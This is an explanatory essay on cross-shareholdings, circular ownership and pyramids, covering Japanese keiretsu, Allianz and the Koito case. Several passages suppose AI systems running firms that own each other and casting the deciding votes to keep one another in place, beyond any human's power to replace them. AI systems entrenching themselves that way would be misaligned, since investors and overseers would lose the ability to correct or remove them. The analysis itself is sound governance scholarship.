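# Cross-shareholdings, circular ownership and the control of AI-run firms

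## Shareholders, managers and the question about AI-run firms

A cross-shareholding exists when two companies each own shares in the other. Large companies in Japan and Germany held one another's shares for decades, and the families behind Korea's big business groups ran chains of holdings between companies. Such holdings matter because shares carry votes that determine who manages a company. When the shareholder is itself a company, its managers cast those votes. Managers whose companies own each other can therefore vote on each other's jobs, using capital that belongs to neither of them. So far those managers have been people. A newer question is what would happen if AI systems managed the companies.

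### What a share gives its holder

A share gives its holder a vote, a part of any profit the company pays out, and a part of what remains if the company closes. Economists call shareholders the residual claimants because they take what is left after employees, suppliers, lenders and the tax office have been paid.

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints its managers. Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* requires a yearly election of directors. Under neighbouring sections, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's whole business under the board's direction, and the board or the company's bylaws determine who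 becomes chief executive and who fills the other senior posts.

Lawyers and economists distinguish cash-flow rights (the share of profits and assets to which a holder is ultimately entitled) from control rights (the power to elect and remove directors and to decide other matters put to a vote). Someone with 10 of a company's 100 shares ordinarily has a tenth of each. Much of what follows concerns ways of separating the two.

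The economist Langlois (2026), in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*, reviews the usual arguments for giving shareholders control of a firm. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that shareholders gain only when more is left after everyone else is paid, so their interest is closest to the value of the whole firm, while everyone else who deals with the company has a narrower aim. The economist Oliver Williamson added that shareholders cannot protect themselves by contract as a lender can, because no particular asset secures their investment, so their only safeguard is a board that answers to them.

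Some legal scholars deny that shareholders own the company. They argue that shareholders own only shares, and that no one can own a company because it is a legal person. Langlois rejects this view. The dispute matters a good deal for arguments about whom a company should serve, but much less for who can dismiss its managers, since both sides agree that shareholders have the votes.

### Who votes the shares that a company owns

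A company can own shares in another company. Before general incorporation laws, the rules regularly barred corporations from owning stock in one another, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 123*. Delaware now broadly allows it. Under the text in FindLaw's *Powers respecting securities of other corporations or entities*, a corporation that owns shares has every right of ownership, "including the right to vote". Watson (2026), in *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, calls the result "Recursive Capital", capital that owns other capital, and sees it as a large part of why companies can grow so far beyond their founders.

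A company that owns shares in another needs a person to act for it at the other company's meetings. Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, in the section headed *Representation of corporations at meetings*, lets the shareholding company's directors appoint this representative by resolution. The shareholding company's own shareholders have no part in the choice. In practice, directors tend to leave such matters to the managers.

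Alder and Birch are two invented companies with 100 shares each. Each owns 40 of the other's shares, and thousands of small investors own the remaining 60 in each company. These investors are outside shareholders, meaning they neither belong to the group nor answer to it.

Birch's managers cast 40 votes when Alder elects its board, and Alder's managers do the same when Birch elects its board. Each group controls by far the largest block of votes in the other firm's board election, and neither has spent any of its own money to get it.

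Now suppose that Alder does badly and the small investors want to remove its directors. Delaware law requires a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so they need 51 votes. Birch's managers side with the directors, so all 51 must come from the investors' own 60 shares. Holders of 85 percent of those shares would have to vote for removal. The investors will very probably lose, even though they own most of the company.

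Birch's managers have no obligation to support Alder's directors and could vote them out. But Alder's managers have 40 votes at Birch, and a hostile vote would probably provoke another in return at the next meeting. Both sides can understand this without signing a contract or even discussing it.

### The ordinary checks on managers

The simplest check on directors is a shareholder vote to remove them. In Britain, shareholders can dismiss a director before the term ends by ordinary resolution (a simple majority of the votes cast), regardless of the director's contract. Delaware has a similar rule, with a large exception for companies that divide their boards into two or three classes and elect one class a year. Shareholders in these companies can remove a director early only for cause (some serious fault), unless the charter provides otherwise. With three equal classes, a challenger who wins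 every contested seat still needs two annual elections to gain a majority.

Voting has a deeper weakness, a collective action problem that is central to Becht, Bolton and Röell's (2003) survey of the field, *Corporate Governance and Control*. A small shareholder has no reason to start a campaign against bad managers, even if it would leave shareholders as a whole far better off, because they would pay the full cost and receive only a small part of the gain. If a campaign cost $1 million and raised the company's value by $100 million, an investor who ran it with a thousandth of the shares would pay $1 million to gain $100,000.

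A hostile takeover avoids this problem by creating one large shareholder. Suppose the shares trade at $60 under the present managers and would be worth $100 under better ones. A bidder offers $75 a share directly to the shareholders. If enough of them sell, the bidder gains a majority, replaces the board and keeps the gain on the shares it bought. Becht and colleagues trace the idea of takeovers as a discipline to writers of around 1960, including Rostow, who wrote that the raider gets stockholders "for once to act as if they really were stockholders". The threat of a bid may itself discipline managers by giving them a reason to keep the share price up.

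The remaining check on managers is for shareholders to sell. They can do so without anyone's consent, and if many sell, the share price falls, new capital becomes more expensive and the managers' own shares lose value. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* describes selling as the only real power of stockholders in the modern corporation, and a very imperfect restraint on managers. Selling also changes nothing by itself, because the shares pass to a buyer and the managers stay in place. It is effective mainly when the low price attracts somebody who wants control.

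Managers are entrenched when they are protected from removal by the people entitled to remove them. Alder and Birch's shareholdings in each other entrench both sets of managers against all three checks. Birch casts its 40 votes against any attempt to dismiss Alder's managers. A bidder for Alder has to buy 51 of the 60 shares actually for sale, because Birch will not sell. Small investors can drive the price down, but however low it goes, this won't bring in a bidder who could take advantage of it.

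Whether entrenchment is harmful is a separate question. Managers whom nobody can dismiss may neglect the business, or they may invest patiently in projects that would make nervous shareholders sell.

### Managers without owners: Berle and Means, and Galbraith

Managers escaped shareholder control long before anyone worried about AI, and in the United States they mostly did so without cross-shareholdings. The classic account is *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. In a passage that Cheffins and Bank quote, they wrote that in the largest American companies "there are no dominant owners".

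The figures came from Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which defined control as the actual power to select the board. Means studied the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the end of 1929, which held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. Management controlled 44 percent of these companies, with 58 percent of the group's wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent, with 6 percent of the wealth. Means had reasonably reliable information for about two thirds of the companies and admitted that many of the percentages rested on careful guesses. Later historians have disputed how general the pattern was, but Cheffins and Bank reviewed that work and still found the separation of ownership from control the right starting point for American companies.

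The Pennsylvania Railroad was the extreme case. Its largest shareholder had about a third of one percent of the stock, its twenty largest together had 2.7 percent, and no director had as much as a tenth of one percent. Shareholders who could not attend the meeting to elect directors could sign a proxy, a form that gave their vote to a committee management had picked. Means wrote that managers could therefore "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, in which the pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next pope.

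This kind of control was vulnerable because it depended on shareholders staying passive. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., with 14.5 percent of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, set out to remove its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, over a scandal. Stewart had the whole board behind him and refused Rockefeller the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the shareholders at great expense and won with 59 percent of all the votes. A less famous and less wealthy man might well have lost, but the votes were available to a challenger who could win over the shareholders. In the invented case of Alder, 40 of the votes are out of a challenger's reach. Means classed management control as a matter of fact without any legal foundation. A cross-shareholding gives it one by putting actual votes in the managers' hands.

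In *The New Industrial State* (1967), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave a different reason for the shareholders' weakness. He thought that power in a large firm goes to whoever has the knowledge its decisions require, and that no single person has enough of it. His example was an imaginary toaster that prints a message on the toast. Engineers, stylists, production planners and market researchers would each have to judge it, and no company president could sensibly overrule them without asking another group of the same kind. Galbraith used the term "technostructure" for everyone who brings specialised knowledge, talent or experience to the firm's group decisions, including people well below the top managers. *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?* (Skidelsky, 1996) summarises the technostructure's chief aims as its own security and the growth of the firm's sales.

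Galbraith argued that outsiders who interfere with such a group make its decisions worse, so the technostructure needs to keep them out, including shareholders. Retained earnings, the profits that a firm keeps instead of paying out, free it from bankers. When shares are scattered among many holders, a shareholder's vote, "if for management, is unnecessary and if against, futile". Galbraith called that vote valueless. This goes too far, because a single small vote may be futile but a majority held by one owner is not. Bidders in the takeover wave of the 1980s would not have paid a premium for shares if the votes had no value.

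### Cross-shareholdings, circular shareholdings and pyramids

Alder and Birch form a cross-shareholding, which needs only two companies. A circular shareholding is a chain of at least three companies in which each owns shares in the next and the last owns shares in the first. For example, Alder could own 30 percent of Birch, Birch 30 percent of Cedar, and Cedar 30 percent of Alder. No two of these companies own shares in each other, so someone who looks only for cross-shareholdings will miss the circle. Both arrangements are called ownership loops, whatever the size of the holdings.

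A pyramid looks similar on paper, but its chain of controlling stakes runs down from one owner and does not return to the top. Suppose a founder owns 51 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of a second company, which owns 51 percent of a factory. The founder picks the board at every level, yet has a claim to only about 13 percent of the factory's profits (51 percent of 51 percent of 51 percent). Means described how the Van Sweringen brothers used such a structure, by 1930, to control eight major American railroads with assets of more than $2 billion, having invested less than $20 million.

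A pyramid separates voting control from the money invested as well as a loop does, but tracing ownership up a pyramid leads to an owner, while tracing it around a loop leads back to the first company. A loop can persist without a person in charge, although it may have one. In the Korean groups, a family ran the companies in the loop through shares it held somewhere in it.

### AI-run firms

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make the management decisions, including how to vote the shares the firm owns. A company whose executives take advice from AI but decide for themselves does not qualify. A firm with human directors can still be AI-run. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI-run firm there would need people on its board. Galbraith warned against confusing decision with ratification. Directors who approve whatever the AI systems propose because they have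 no means of checking it are only ratifying the systems' decisions.

If AI systems run Alder and Birch and each company owns 40 percent of the other, the small investors keep the slim chance they had before. If each holding rises to 51 percent and the law lets those shares vote, the investors cannot remove a single director of either company, even if they all agree. The AI systems would in practice control the deciding votes, and each firm's systems would keep the other's in place. If the managers were human, those votes would at least belong to a handful of people, who retire, fall out and have reputations to lose. The investors would still own 49 percent of both companies and would collect whatever dividends the boards chose to pay.

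A human principal is a person for whom a firm's managers are supposed to act and who can replace those managers. In the last example, the managers are still supposed to act for the investors. If AI systems manage the firms, and the firms own each other, can any person still replace the managers?

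## How mutual holdings separate votes from money

When companies own shares in each other, outside shareholders' share of the votes differs from their share of the claims on the companies' assets. The calculation is short for Alder and Birch, which each own 40 percent of the other.

Suppose each company has factories, inventory and cash worth 100 (in millions of dollars, after debts), not counting its shares in the other. Alder is then worth 100 plus 40 percent of Birch's value, and the same holds for Birch. Since the companies are identical, they have the same value V, so V = 100 + 0.4V, which gives V = 100/0.6, or about 167. Together the two companies show equity of about 333 but have only 200 of real assets.

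The extra 133 is double counting. A dollar in Alder's bank account adds a dollar to Alder's value and 40 cents to Birch's, because Birch owns 40 percent of Alder. It then adds another 16 cents to Alder's value, and so on in ever smaller amounts. The outside investors lose nothing by this on paper. They own 60 percent of each company, and 60 percent of 167 is 100, so all the real assets are ultimately theirs, but they have only 60 percent of the votes.

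Companies can create this kind of capital without raising any money. If Birch pays 50 in cash for new Alder shares, and Alder uses that cash to buy new Birch shares, both balance sheets show 50 more in capital and each company's managers gain a block of votes in the other. Levy and Szafarz (2017) argue in *Cross-Ownership* that this combination of inflated capital and indirect votes can make cross-ownership a key device for entrenching managers.

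### The ownership matrix

With more than two companies the same reasoning needs a table. Let A be the list of the companies' own assets and V the list of their equity values. C is a square table, or matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the fraction of company j that company i owns. Each company's value is its own assets plus its stakes in the others:

V = A + CV

Moving CV to the left gives (I − C)V = A, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number one. The solution is

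V = (I − C)⁻¹A = A + CA + C²A + …

The series is the matrix version of the dollar going back and forth between Alder and Birch. The term A counts the assets themselves, CA counts direct stakes in companies that own assets, and C²A counts stakes in companies that own such stakes.

If we add up the equation over all the companies, total equity equals total real assets plus the value of the shares held inside the group. Subtracting those inside shares from both sides shows that the outsiders' shares are worth the same as the real assets. Outsiders together are therefore entitled to exactly the real assets, however complicated the holdings are.

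Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo worked out this accounting in 1989 in a study of business groups. David Ellerman published the same algebra in 1991. In *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory*, Ellerman (1995) recounts that the algebra grew out of an attempt to model how privatizing firms in the former Yugoslavia might come to own one another. He recognised (I − C)⁻¹ as the inverse that economists already used for industries that buy one another's products, and thought the application to ownership was new.

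Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, credit Brioschi and colleagues with the basic framework and use it to study how one organisation's failure spreads to others. Their paper, published in final form in 2014, made the equations widely known, and *Financial Contagion Networks as Annealing-Ready Ising Systems* (2026) still builds on them. In Elliott, Golub and Jackson's model, a company fails when the value held by its outside investors falls too low. The inflated total cannot prevent this, because it counts the same capital more than once.

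The matrix matters most when holdings are uneven. The *Online Appendix* (2014) to Elliott and colleagues' paper gives an example with three firms. Firm 1 owns 75 percent of Firm 2 and 75 percent of Firm 3. Firm 2 owns 85 percent of Firm 1 and 10 percent of Firm 3, and Firm 3 owns 10 percent of Firm 1. Although Firm 2 directly owns only 10 percent of Firm 3, it owns most of Firm 1, which owns most of Firm 3. Firm 2's outside shareholders are therefore ultimately entitled to 66 percent of Firm 3's assets, as well as 77 percent of Firm 1's and 83 percent of Firm 2's.

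These shareholders have a claim to most of the group's wealth but cannot win a vote at any of its firms. They hold 25 percent of the votes at Firm 2, and Firm 1's managers cast the other 75 percent. Firm 2's managers cast 85 percent of the votes at Firm 1.

### Twelve firms at 5 percent

A group can also close itself off with small stakes, which are harder to spot than stakes of 75 or 85 percent. In *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999), the economist Katsuhito Iwai imagined twelve companies that each hold 5 percent of every other. Each company then has eleven shareholders inside the group, which together hold 55 percent of it. The twelve form a closed loop, a group of companies that together hold a majority of the votes in each member.

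Iwai counted only the votes, but the ownership equation gives the value of each holding. If each company has real assets of 100, its equity is V = 100 + 0.55V, so V = 100/0.45, or about 222. The twelve companies therefore show total equity of about 2,667 on real assets of 1,200. Outsiders' 45 percent of each company is worth 100, so they are still entitled to the full value of the real assets even though they no longer hold a majority of the votes.

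Iwai chose 5 percent because Japanese law barred a bank from owning more than that of any domestic company, and American law set a similar ceiling for the parent companies of banks. Under a lower ceiling, a larger group can still hold a majority. If fifty-two companies each hold 1 percent of every other, the group holds 51 percent of the votes in each, and each company's equity is 100/0.49, or about 204. Iwai concluded that it is practically impossible to prevent companies from becoming their own owners, "if they so wish".

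That goes further than the arithmetic supports. A limit on each holder's stake would not stop these groups, but a limit on the group's combined stake would. The wish also has to be unanimous, or nearly so, because in either group, if two companies defected, outsiders voting together would have the majority. The managers of eleven companies might well stay loyal to a twelfth, but keeping fifty-one together is harder. In practice some outsiders never vote, so the group could withstand slightly more defection.

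### When the outsiders' share approaches zero

If every company in a group has assets of 100 and the group holds a fraction c of each, the equity value of each company is 100/(1 − c). As c approaches 1, this value on paper grows without limit and the outsiders' share of the votes shrinks, but their claim on each company's assets stays at 100.

| Share of each company held inside the group | Equity value of each company | Outsiders' votes | Outsiders' claim per company |
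|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 55% | 222 | 45% | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 100% | no solution | none | no outsiders left |

In the last row the equation becomes V = 100 + V, which has no solution. The factories and cash still exist, and a buyer would still pay 100 for each company's assets, so the companies are neither worthless nor infinitely valuable. The equation divides those assets among the people outside the group who are ultimately entitled to them, by following every dollar from company to company until it reaches one of them. The calculation fails in a fully closed loop because the members hold all of one another's shares, so every dividend goes to another member and there is no outside shareholder to receive it.

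Elliott and colleagues point out that the equation still works when some companies have no outside shareholders, provided that value can pass from them, through other companies, to one that does. Suppose Iwai's twelve companies own all of one another except for 1 percent of one company, which belongs to an outside investor. Under the equation, that investor is entitled to the whole 1,200, despite having only 1 percent of the votes in one company and none in the other eleven.

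Such an entitlement can be worth very little in cash. The mathematics assumes that each company passes on everything it receives, which Ellerman says is the interesting assumption, not the realistic one. In practice, boards decide how much to pay out. Suppose each company earns 10 a year from its own business, and its board pays out half of all its income, including the dividends it receives. Without cross-shareholdings, outsiders would receive 5 a year per company. With 55 percent of the shares inside the group they receive about 3.1, and with 99 percent inside they receive about 0.1, because managers keep half of the money each time it passes through a company. The retained profits add to the assets that outsiders are entitled to on paper, but with 1 percent of the votes they cannot make a board pay.

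### Pyramids and dual-class shares

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) compared three devices that separate control from cash-flow rights: cross-shareholdings, pyramids and dual-class shares, in which one class of a company's shares carries more votes than another. A simple way to compare the three is by how small a share of the cash-flow rights someone can hold while controlling a majority of the votes.

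In the earlier pyramid of 51 percent stakes, the founder's claim fell to 13 percent at the third company and would fall to 7 percent at a fourth. Each further reduction requires another company and another set of minority investors. If a company has shares with ten votes and shares with one, an owner who holds all the ten-vote shares needs just over 9 percent of the capital for a majority of the votes. If most of the shares carry no votes, that figure can fall as low as the founder wants and investors will accept.

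The chapter illustrates cross-shareholdings with two companies that each own a fraction h of the other and one owner who holds a fraction s of each. If the companies vote as the owner wishes, the owner controls s + h of the votes in each company. The owner's claim on the assets is s/(1 − h). With h at 45 percent and s at 6 percent, the owner has 51 percent of the votes and a claim on 11 percent of the assets. Raising h to 50 percent and lowering s to 1 percent keeps the votes at 51 percent but reduces the claim to 2 percent. Bebchuk and colleagues proved that for any claim, however small, some combination of s and h gives the owner control.

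All three devices can therefore make the gap very wide, but only the loop can work without an owner. Once h passes 50 percent, the two companies would still hold a majority stake in each other even if the owner sold out.

Levy and Szafarz (2011), in *Corporate Control with Cross-Ownership*, the working paper that preceded their 2017 article, dispute the idea that such a structure mainly serves an outside owner. The proof allows for only one large owner, but they add a rival. Each owner holds 30 percent of both companies, and the companies hold 40 percent of each other. Together the owners have 60 percent, so they decide everything when they agree. When they disagree, each company's vote depends on the other's. The companies could consistently both vote yes or both vote no, and neither owner can settle which. A very small controlling stake is also fragile, because a rival can buy a slightly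 larger one.

Levy and Szafarz conclude that cross-ownership mainly protects the managers of the companies in the loop. This is persuasive for a group with scattered shareholders, because the managers decide how the companies vote. It is less persuasive where one family already appoints the managers, as in the Korean groups, and the analysis by Bebchuk and colleagues seems more accurate for those cases.

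### Why counting majorities can mislead

Money is divided among a company's shareholders in proportion to their holdings, but the company generally votes the shares it owns in other companies as a single block. If holders of 60 percent of its shares favour a proposal at another company, it usually votes all its shares there in favour, and the other 40 percent have no effect on that vote.

Ellerman shows the effect with two investors, one with $400 and the other with $500. If both invest directly in a company, the second investor has the majority. But they could instead invest through two parent companies, one with all of the first investor's $400 and $200 from the second, and the other with the second investor's remaining $300. The first investor then has two thirds of the larger parent, which has two thirds of the company below, and so controls that company despite investing less. If the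 parents instead split their votes in proportion to their own shareholders' stakes, the second investor would have five ninths of the votes and keep the majority.

In Ellerman's larger example, an investor named after J. P. Morgan owns 51 percent of Firm 1. Firm 1 owns 51 percent of Firm 2, the two together own 51 percent of Firm 3, and the pattern continues down to Firm 5. Firms 2 to 5 share the remaining 49 percent of Firm 1, so the structure is a pyramid with loops running back to the top. If each firm casts its shares as a block, Morgan controls all five. If each firm instead passes its shareholders' votes through in proportion, the ownership matrix determines each investor's share of the votes as well as of the money. Morgan then has 62 percent at Firm 1, 32 percent at Firm 2 and 18 percent at Firm 5, and loses control of every firm but the first. Block voting therefore accounts for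 the entire gap between Morgan's 18 percent of Firm 5's assets and full control of its board.

Looking for a shareholder with more than half the votes can also miss control. A shareholder with 25 percent may decide nearly every vote if the other holdings are small and scattered. Voting-power indices are meant to measure this. The Banzhaf index, which dates from 1965, counts how often one shareholder's choice would change the result of a yes-or-no vote, across all the ways the other shareholders could vote.

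### Measuring the managers' votes: Allianz

The German insurer Allianz became the standard test case. Before 2000, many listed German companies belonged to a network of cross-shareholdings centred on banks and insurers, known as "Deutschland AG", according to the University of Oxford's law faculty blog (2023). In 1998 no shareholder held close to a majority of Allianz. The reinsurer Munich Re owned 25 percent, Dresdner Bank, Deutsche Bank and Bayerische Hypotheken- und Wechsel-Bank owned 10 percent each, and Bayerische Vereinsbank and the Finck family owned 5 percent each. Allianz in turn owned 25 percent of Munich Re, between 22 and 23 percent each of Dresdner Bank and Bayerische Hypotheken- und Wechsel-Bank, and 5 percent of Deutsche Bank.

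Levy and Szafarz first calculated the Banzhaf index as if Allianz owned no shares in its own shareholders. They assumed that the small investors' votes split evenly. The five named shareholders other than Munich Re can then vote in 32 ways, and Munich Re's vote decides the result in 26 of them. That gives Munich Re an index of 81.3 percent with a quarter of the shares. Each bank with 10 percent of the shares has an index of 18.8 percent, and each 5 percent holder has 6.3 percent.

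The ordinary index doesn't work once the loops are put back, because the same votes by outside owners can lead to more than one outcome, and the outcome can depend on which company votes first. So Levy and Szafarz simulated a sequence of votes. Every shareholder and company starts with a yes or a no. The computer picks a company at random, sets its vote to match the majority of its direct shareholders, and repeats this until no company would change its vote. The companies have to vote one at a time, because two that start on opposite sides and switch together could keep swapping forever. One company's power over another is how much its starting vote changes the chance that the other ends on yes. A company can even have power over itself, if its starting vote affects its own final vote through the companies it owns shares in.

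With the loops included, Allianz has an index of 59.4 percent over its own decisions. Munich Re's index falls from 81.3 to 35.9 percent, and those of the three banks with 10 percent stakes fall to just under 8 percent each. The Finck family and Bayerische Vereinsbank each have 5 percent. These figures need not add up to 100. Because managers vote the shares that Allianz owns, Levy and Szafarz interpret the 59.4 percent as the managers' power.

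They also warn that the number is probably too high, as the model's treatment of Deutsche Bank shows. Allianz held 5 percent of the bank and is its only shareholder in the data. The model treats the other 95 percent as held by small investors whose votes cancel out, so Allianz always decides how Deutsche Bank votes on Allianz. The real holders of that 95 percent would often have disagreed. The figure of zero without loops follows from the setup, because a company that owns no shares in its shareholders has no chain of holdings leading back to itself. The simulation does establish that minority stakes of 5 to 25 percent can give managers real weight in votes on their own company, but there are too few data on Allianz to tell how much.

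## How cross-shareholdings protected Japanese managers

Unlike Allianz's managers, who relied on a handful of large shareholders, Japanese managers relied on many small ones. They assembled most of these holdings between about 1950 and the early 1970s. Before that, individuals had owned most of the shares in the economy.

### From family pyramids to friendly companies

Before the Second World War, a few families controlled many of the largest Japanese companies through zaibatsu, groups structured roughly as pyramids with a family holding company at the top. The biggest were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. After 1945 the American occupation broke them up. It made the families exchange their shares for government bonds, which inflation soon left almost worthless, and a commission sold the shares to employees and the public, often very cheaply. A 1947 law banned holding companies. In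 1950 individuals held 61 percent of Japanese shares, according to the stock exchange figures in Seki and Clarke's *The Evolution of Corporate Governance in Japan*.

Scattered ownership was not as new as this history suggests. Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, found that it was also common before the war, when shareholders had little legal protection. It declined only after the post-war reforms had made that protection strong.

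The new shareholders were easy to buy out. Share prices roughly halved between September 1949 and July 1950, and raiders began buying large stakes. By 1952 Kyujiro Fujinami, a former security guard at the Tokyo Stock Exchange, had bought 250,000 of the 720,000 shares in Youwa Properties, which managed land for the old Mitsubishi group, and was demanding seats on its board. Youwa could not legally buy back its own shares, so other Mitsubishi companies bought Fujinami's in small blocks. They paid 1,600 yen a share when the market price was 240, or about 340 million yen more than the shares' market value. Paying a raider a premium to go away is called greenmail.

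The presidents of the former Mitsubishi companies had been meeting for lunch every Friday since 1946. They seem to have concluded from the Youwa affair that a permanent arrangement would be cheaper than paying off raiders. If each company held a few percent of every other's shares, no raider could get as far as Fujinami had. The Mitsui and Sumitomo presidents had similar clubs by about 1950. Three more groups, Fuyo, Sanwa and Daiichi-Kangin, formed around large banks from the 1960s.

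### The opening to foreign capital

Corporate shareholding rose again in the late 1960s, as Japan relaxed its controls on foreign investment. The usual explanation is that managers feared American bidders and placed their companies' shares with friendly firms before any arrived. Japanese business and government leaders gave this reason themselves.

Weinstein (1996), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Keiretsu*, doubts that cross-shareholdings grew because managers feared takeovers. Corporations and financial institutions already held 55 percent of Japanese shares in 1966, and he asks why managers would feel exposed at 55 percent and safe at 66. Foreign ownership rose by less than one percentage point over the period. Most of the growth in corporate and financial shareholdings had also happened before the takeover law of 1971 and the American company Bendix's small bid in 1972, which some authors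 cite as reasons for it.

He gives more weight to ordinary government policy. Tax deductions drew household savings into life insurance, and the insurers put much of the money into shares. When share prices fell by 27 percent in 1963, banks and the government set up a company to support the market. In its first year, the company bought 2 percent of all the shares in Japan. Shares bought to support the market eventually have to be sold, which gives managers a chance to find buyers they like.

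Weinstein's dates disprove the story about 1971 and 1972. They are weaker evidence against the idea that managers feared takeovers, because a defence has to be ready before a bidder appears, and he concedes that companies with less than half of their shares in friendly hands may have accounted for the increase. Both explanations could also be true, since managers could have wanted friendly shareholders while tax law and the market rescue made them easier to find. By 1990 individuals held only 20 percent of Japanese shares, and the proportion held by non-financial companies had grown from 11 to 30 percent.

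### Inside the Sumitomo group

Each of the six groups had a large bank, an insurer or two, a trading company and manufacturers from many industries. Iwai reproduces a table of the stakes that the twenty core Sumitomo companies held in one another in 1993. Most were between zero and a few percent. Sumitomo Bank held between 3.3 and 5 percent of every core company in which it could own shares, within the legal limit for banks.

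Added together, the small stakes gave the group 17 percent of Sumitomo Real Estate, 26 percent of the electronics company NEC and 33 percent of Sumitomo Cement. The highest totals, 48 percent each of Sumitomo Bakelite and Sumitomo Light Metals, each included one large stake: Sumitomo Chemical held 22 percent of the first and Sumitomo Metals held 23 percent of the second. The group did not hold 50 percent of any of the companies, so its core fell short of a closed loop, unlike the twelve companies in Iwai's thought experiment.

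Sumitomo was also one of the tighter groups. In 1989 its core companies held 27.5 percent of the average Sumitomo firm. The figure was 35.5 percent for Mitsubishi, 19.5 percent for Mitsui, and between 14 and 17 percent for the three newer groups.

Much of this was not strictly cross-shareholding. Sumitomo Life held up to 9 percent of the other companies, but as a mutual insurer it belonged to its policyholders and had no shares for the others to hold in return. Financial companies also did most of the shareholding. Among the Mitsui group's manufacturers in 1993, Weinstein found only eight of 88 possible cross-shareholdings, and most of those eight involved less than 1 percent of a company. But every manufacturer held shares in all the group's financial companies, so the group's shareholdings centered on its bank and insurers.

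### Holders who would not sell

These holdings were useful to managers because of an understanding, seldom if ever written down, that the holder would keep the shares and support the managers. The Japanese called such a holder a stable shareholder. A group's securities firm usually kept the share certificates in its vault, so a holder could hardly sell its shares without the company that had issued them finding out.

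Insurers had a commercial reason to cooperate. Companies in the six groups mostly bought their property and casualty insurance from the insurer that held the largest stake in them. In effect, the insurer was selling a policy with a promise to keep some of the customer's shares off the market. Weinstein reports that insurers owned 17 percent of Japanese equity but accounted for only 1 percent of trading.

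According to *Corporate Ownership and Governance Reforms in Japan* (Hayashi, 2013), group companies voted for one another's managers at shareholder meetings, and the managers' proposals almost never failed. As late as 1998, when cross-shareholdings had already begun to decline, more than 80 percent of meetings ended without a question. Stable shareholders and racketeers known as sokaiya both contributed to this silence. The sokaiya bought a few shares in a company and took money from its managers, either for keeping the meeting quiet or for not disrupting it themselves.

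In a 1993 survey reported by Iwai, 84 percent of the 586 listed companies that replied said stable shareholders held more than half of their shares. On average, stable shareholders held 61 percent. Only 23 percent of the average company's shares belonged to companies in which it held shares itself, and such mutual holdings made up more than half of the shares at only about one company in eleven. Most managers therefore depended for a stable majority on banks, insurers, suppliers and customers, many of which owned shares in the company although it owned none of theirs.

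These are managers' own estimates of who was loyal to them, and few managers had ever had to test them. But raiders seem to have believed them. Three takeover bids were reported in Japan between 1971 and 1990. The American regulator received 1,032 reports of bids between 1985 and 1990 alone, in a stock market only about a third larger by value. Both counts may include friendly bids, and Japanese companies could also merge without a bid. Even so, completed mergers and acquisitions in the late 1980s were about thirteen times as large in the United States as in Japan, relative to the size of each stock market.

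### Koito: the largest shareholder without a seat

T. Boone Pickens, a Texas oilman famous for raids on American oil companies, tested the arrangement in 1989. In March his investment company bought 20.2 percent of Koito Manufacturing, a maker of car headlamps, and he later raised the stake to 26.2 percent. According to Recio's *Shareholders' Rights in Japan*, Toyota then owned 19 percent of Koito and bought about half of its output, and three former Toyota employees sat on Koito's board.

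Pickens, now the largest shareholder, asked for three board seats as well. Koito refused, although it gave one to Matsushita Electric, which held only 5 percent of the shares, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pickens Girds for Showdown With Japanese Company*. About 200 shareholders attended the annual meeting that June. Only Pickens raised a hand for his motion, according to the newspaper's *Denied Seat, Pickens Asks If It's Because He's 'Not Japanese'* (1989).

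Pickens prepared more thoroughly for the 1990 meeting. He advertised in Japanese newspapers and sent a videotape to more than 4,000 shareholders. He and Koito reportedly spent over $1.5 million each. Two days before the vote, he had proxies for about 1.4 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Koito Says Pickens Will Lose Bid for Board Seats* (1990). He proposed four directors, a higher dividend, fuller disclosure and a rule against greenmail, and lost on all of them.

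Pickens could hardly have won. According to *Pickens Denies Deal in Japan Is a Hostile Move*, Japanese companies held more than 60 percent of Koito's shares and were not inclined to sell. If every other shareholder had voted with him, he would have had less than 40 percent. He also spent two years in the Tokyo courts trying to see company records that he said the law opened to any holder of more than 10 percent. In 1991 he sold his stake back to its former owner, by his own account without a profit. He complained in *The Heck With Japanese Business* (1991) of a "cartel system" that kept Koito captive.

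Koito's managers accused Pickens of planning greenmail with Kitaro Watanabe, the car dealer who had sold him the shares. Pickens denied the plan but would not discuss his relationship with Watanabe, who had an alleged history of greenmail and had financed the purchase, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) later reported. Koito's other shareholders therefore had a respectable reason to vote against him. It is unclear how they would have treated a challenger with independent money, but that challenger would still have needed support from some of the same 60 percent.

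### Whether the managers answered to anybody

Japanese managers paid little attention to shareholders. In a 1988 survey of managers that Iwai cites, only 3 percent of the Japanese respondents put capital gains for shareholders among their three main goals, compared with 63 percent of a much smaller American sample. Boards did little to supervise them. In 1998 the average company in the Nikkei 225 share index had 25 directors, and Seki and Clarke's figures imply only one outside director for every five companies. Most of the others had risen through the firm and owed their careers to the president they were supposed to monitor.

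Koito's managers, however, clearly answered to Toyota. Their president had worked there for 28 years, and Toyota could have ruined Koito by buying headlamps elsewhere. Pickens claimed that Toyota used this power to get low prices. If he was right, Toyota was collecting its return as a customer, at the expense of Koito's other shareholders.
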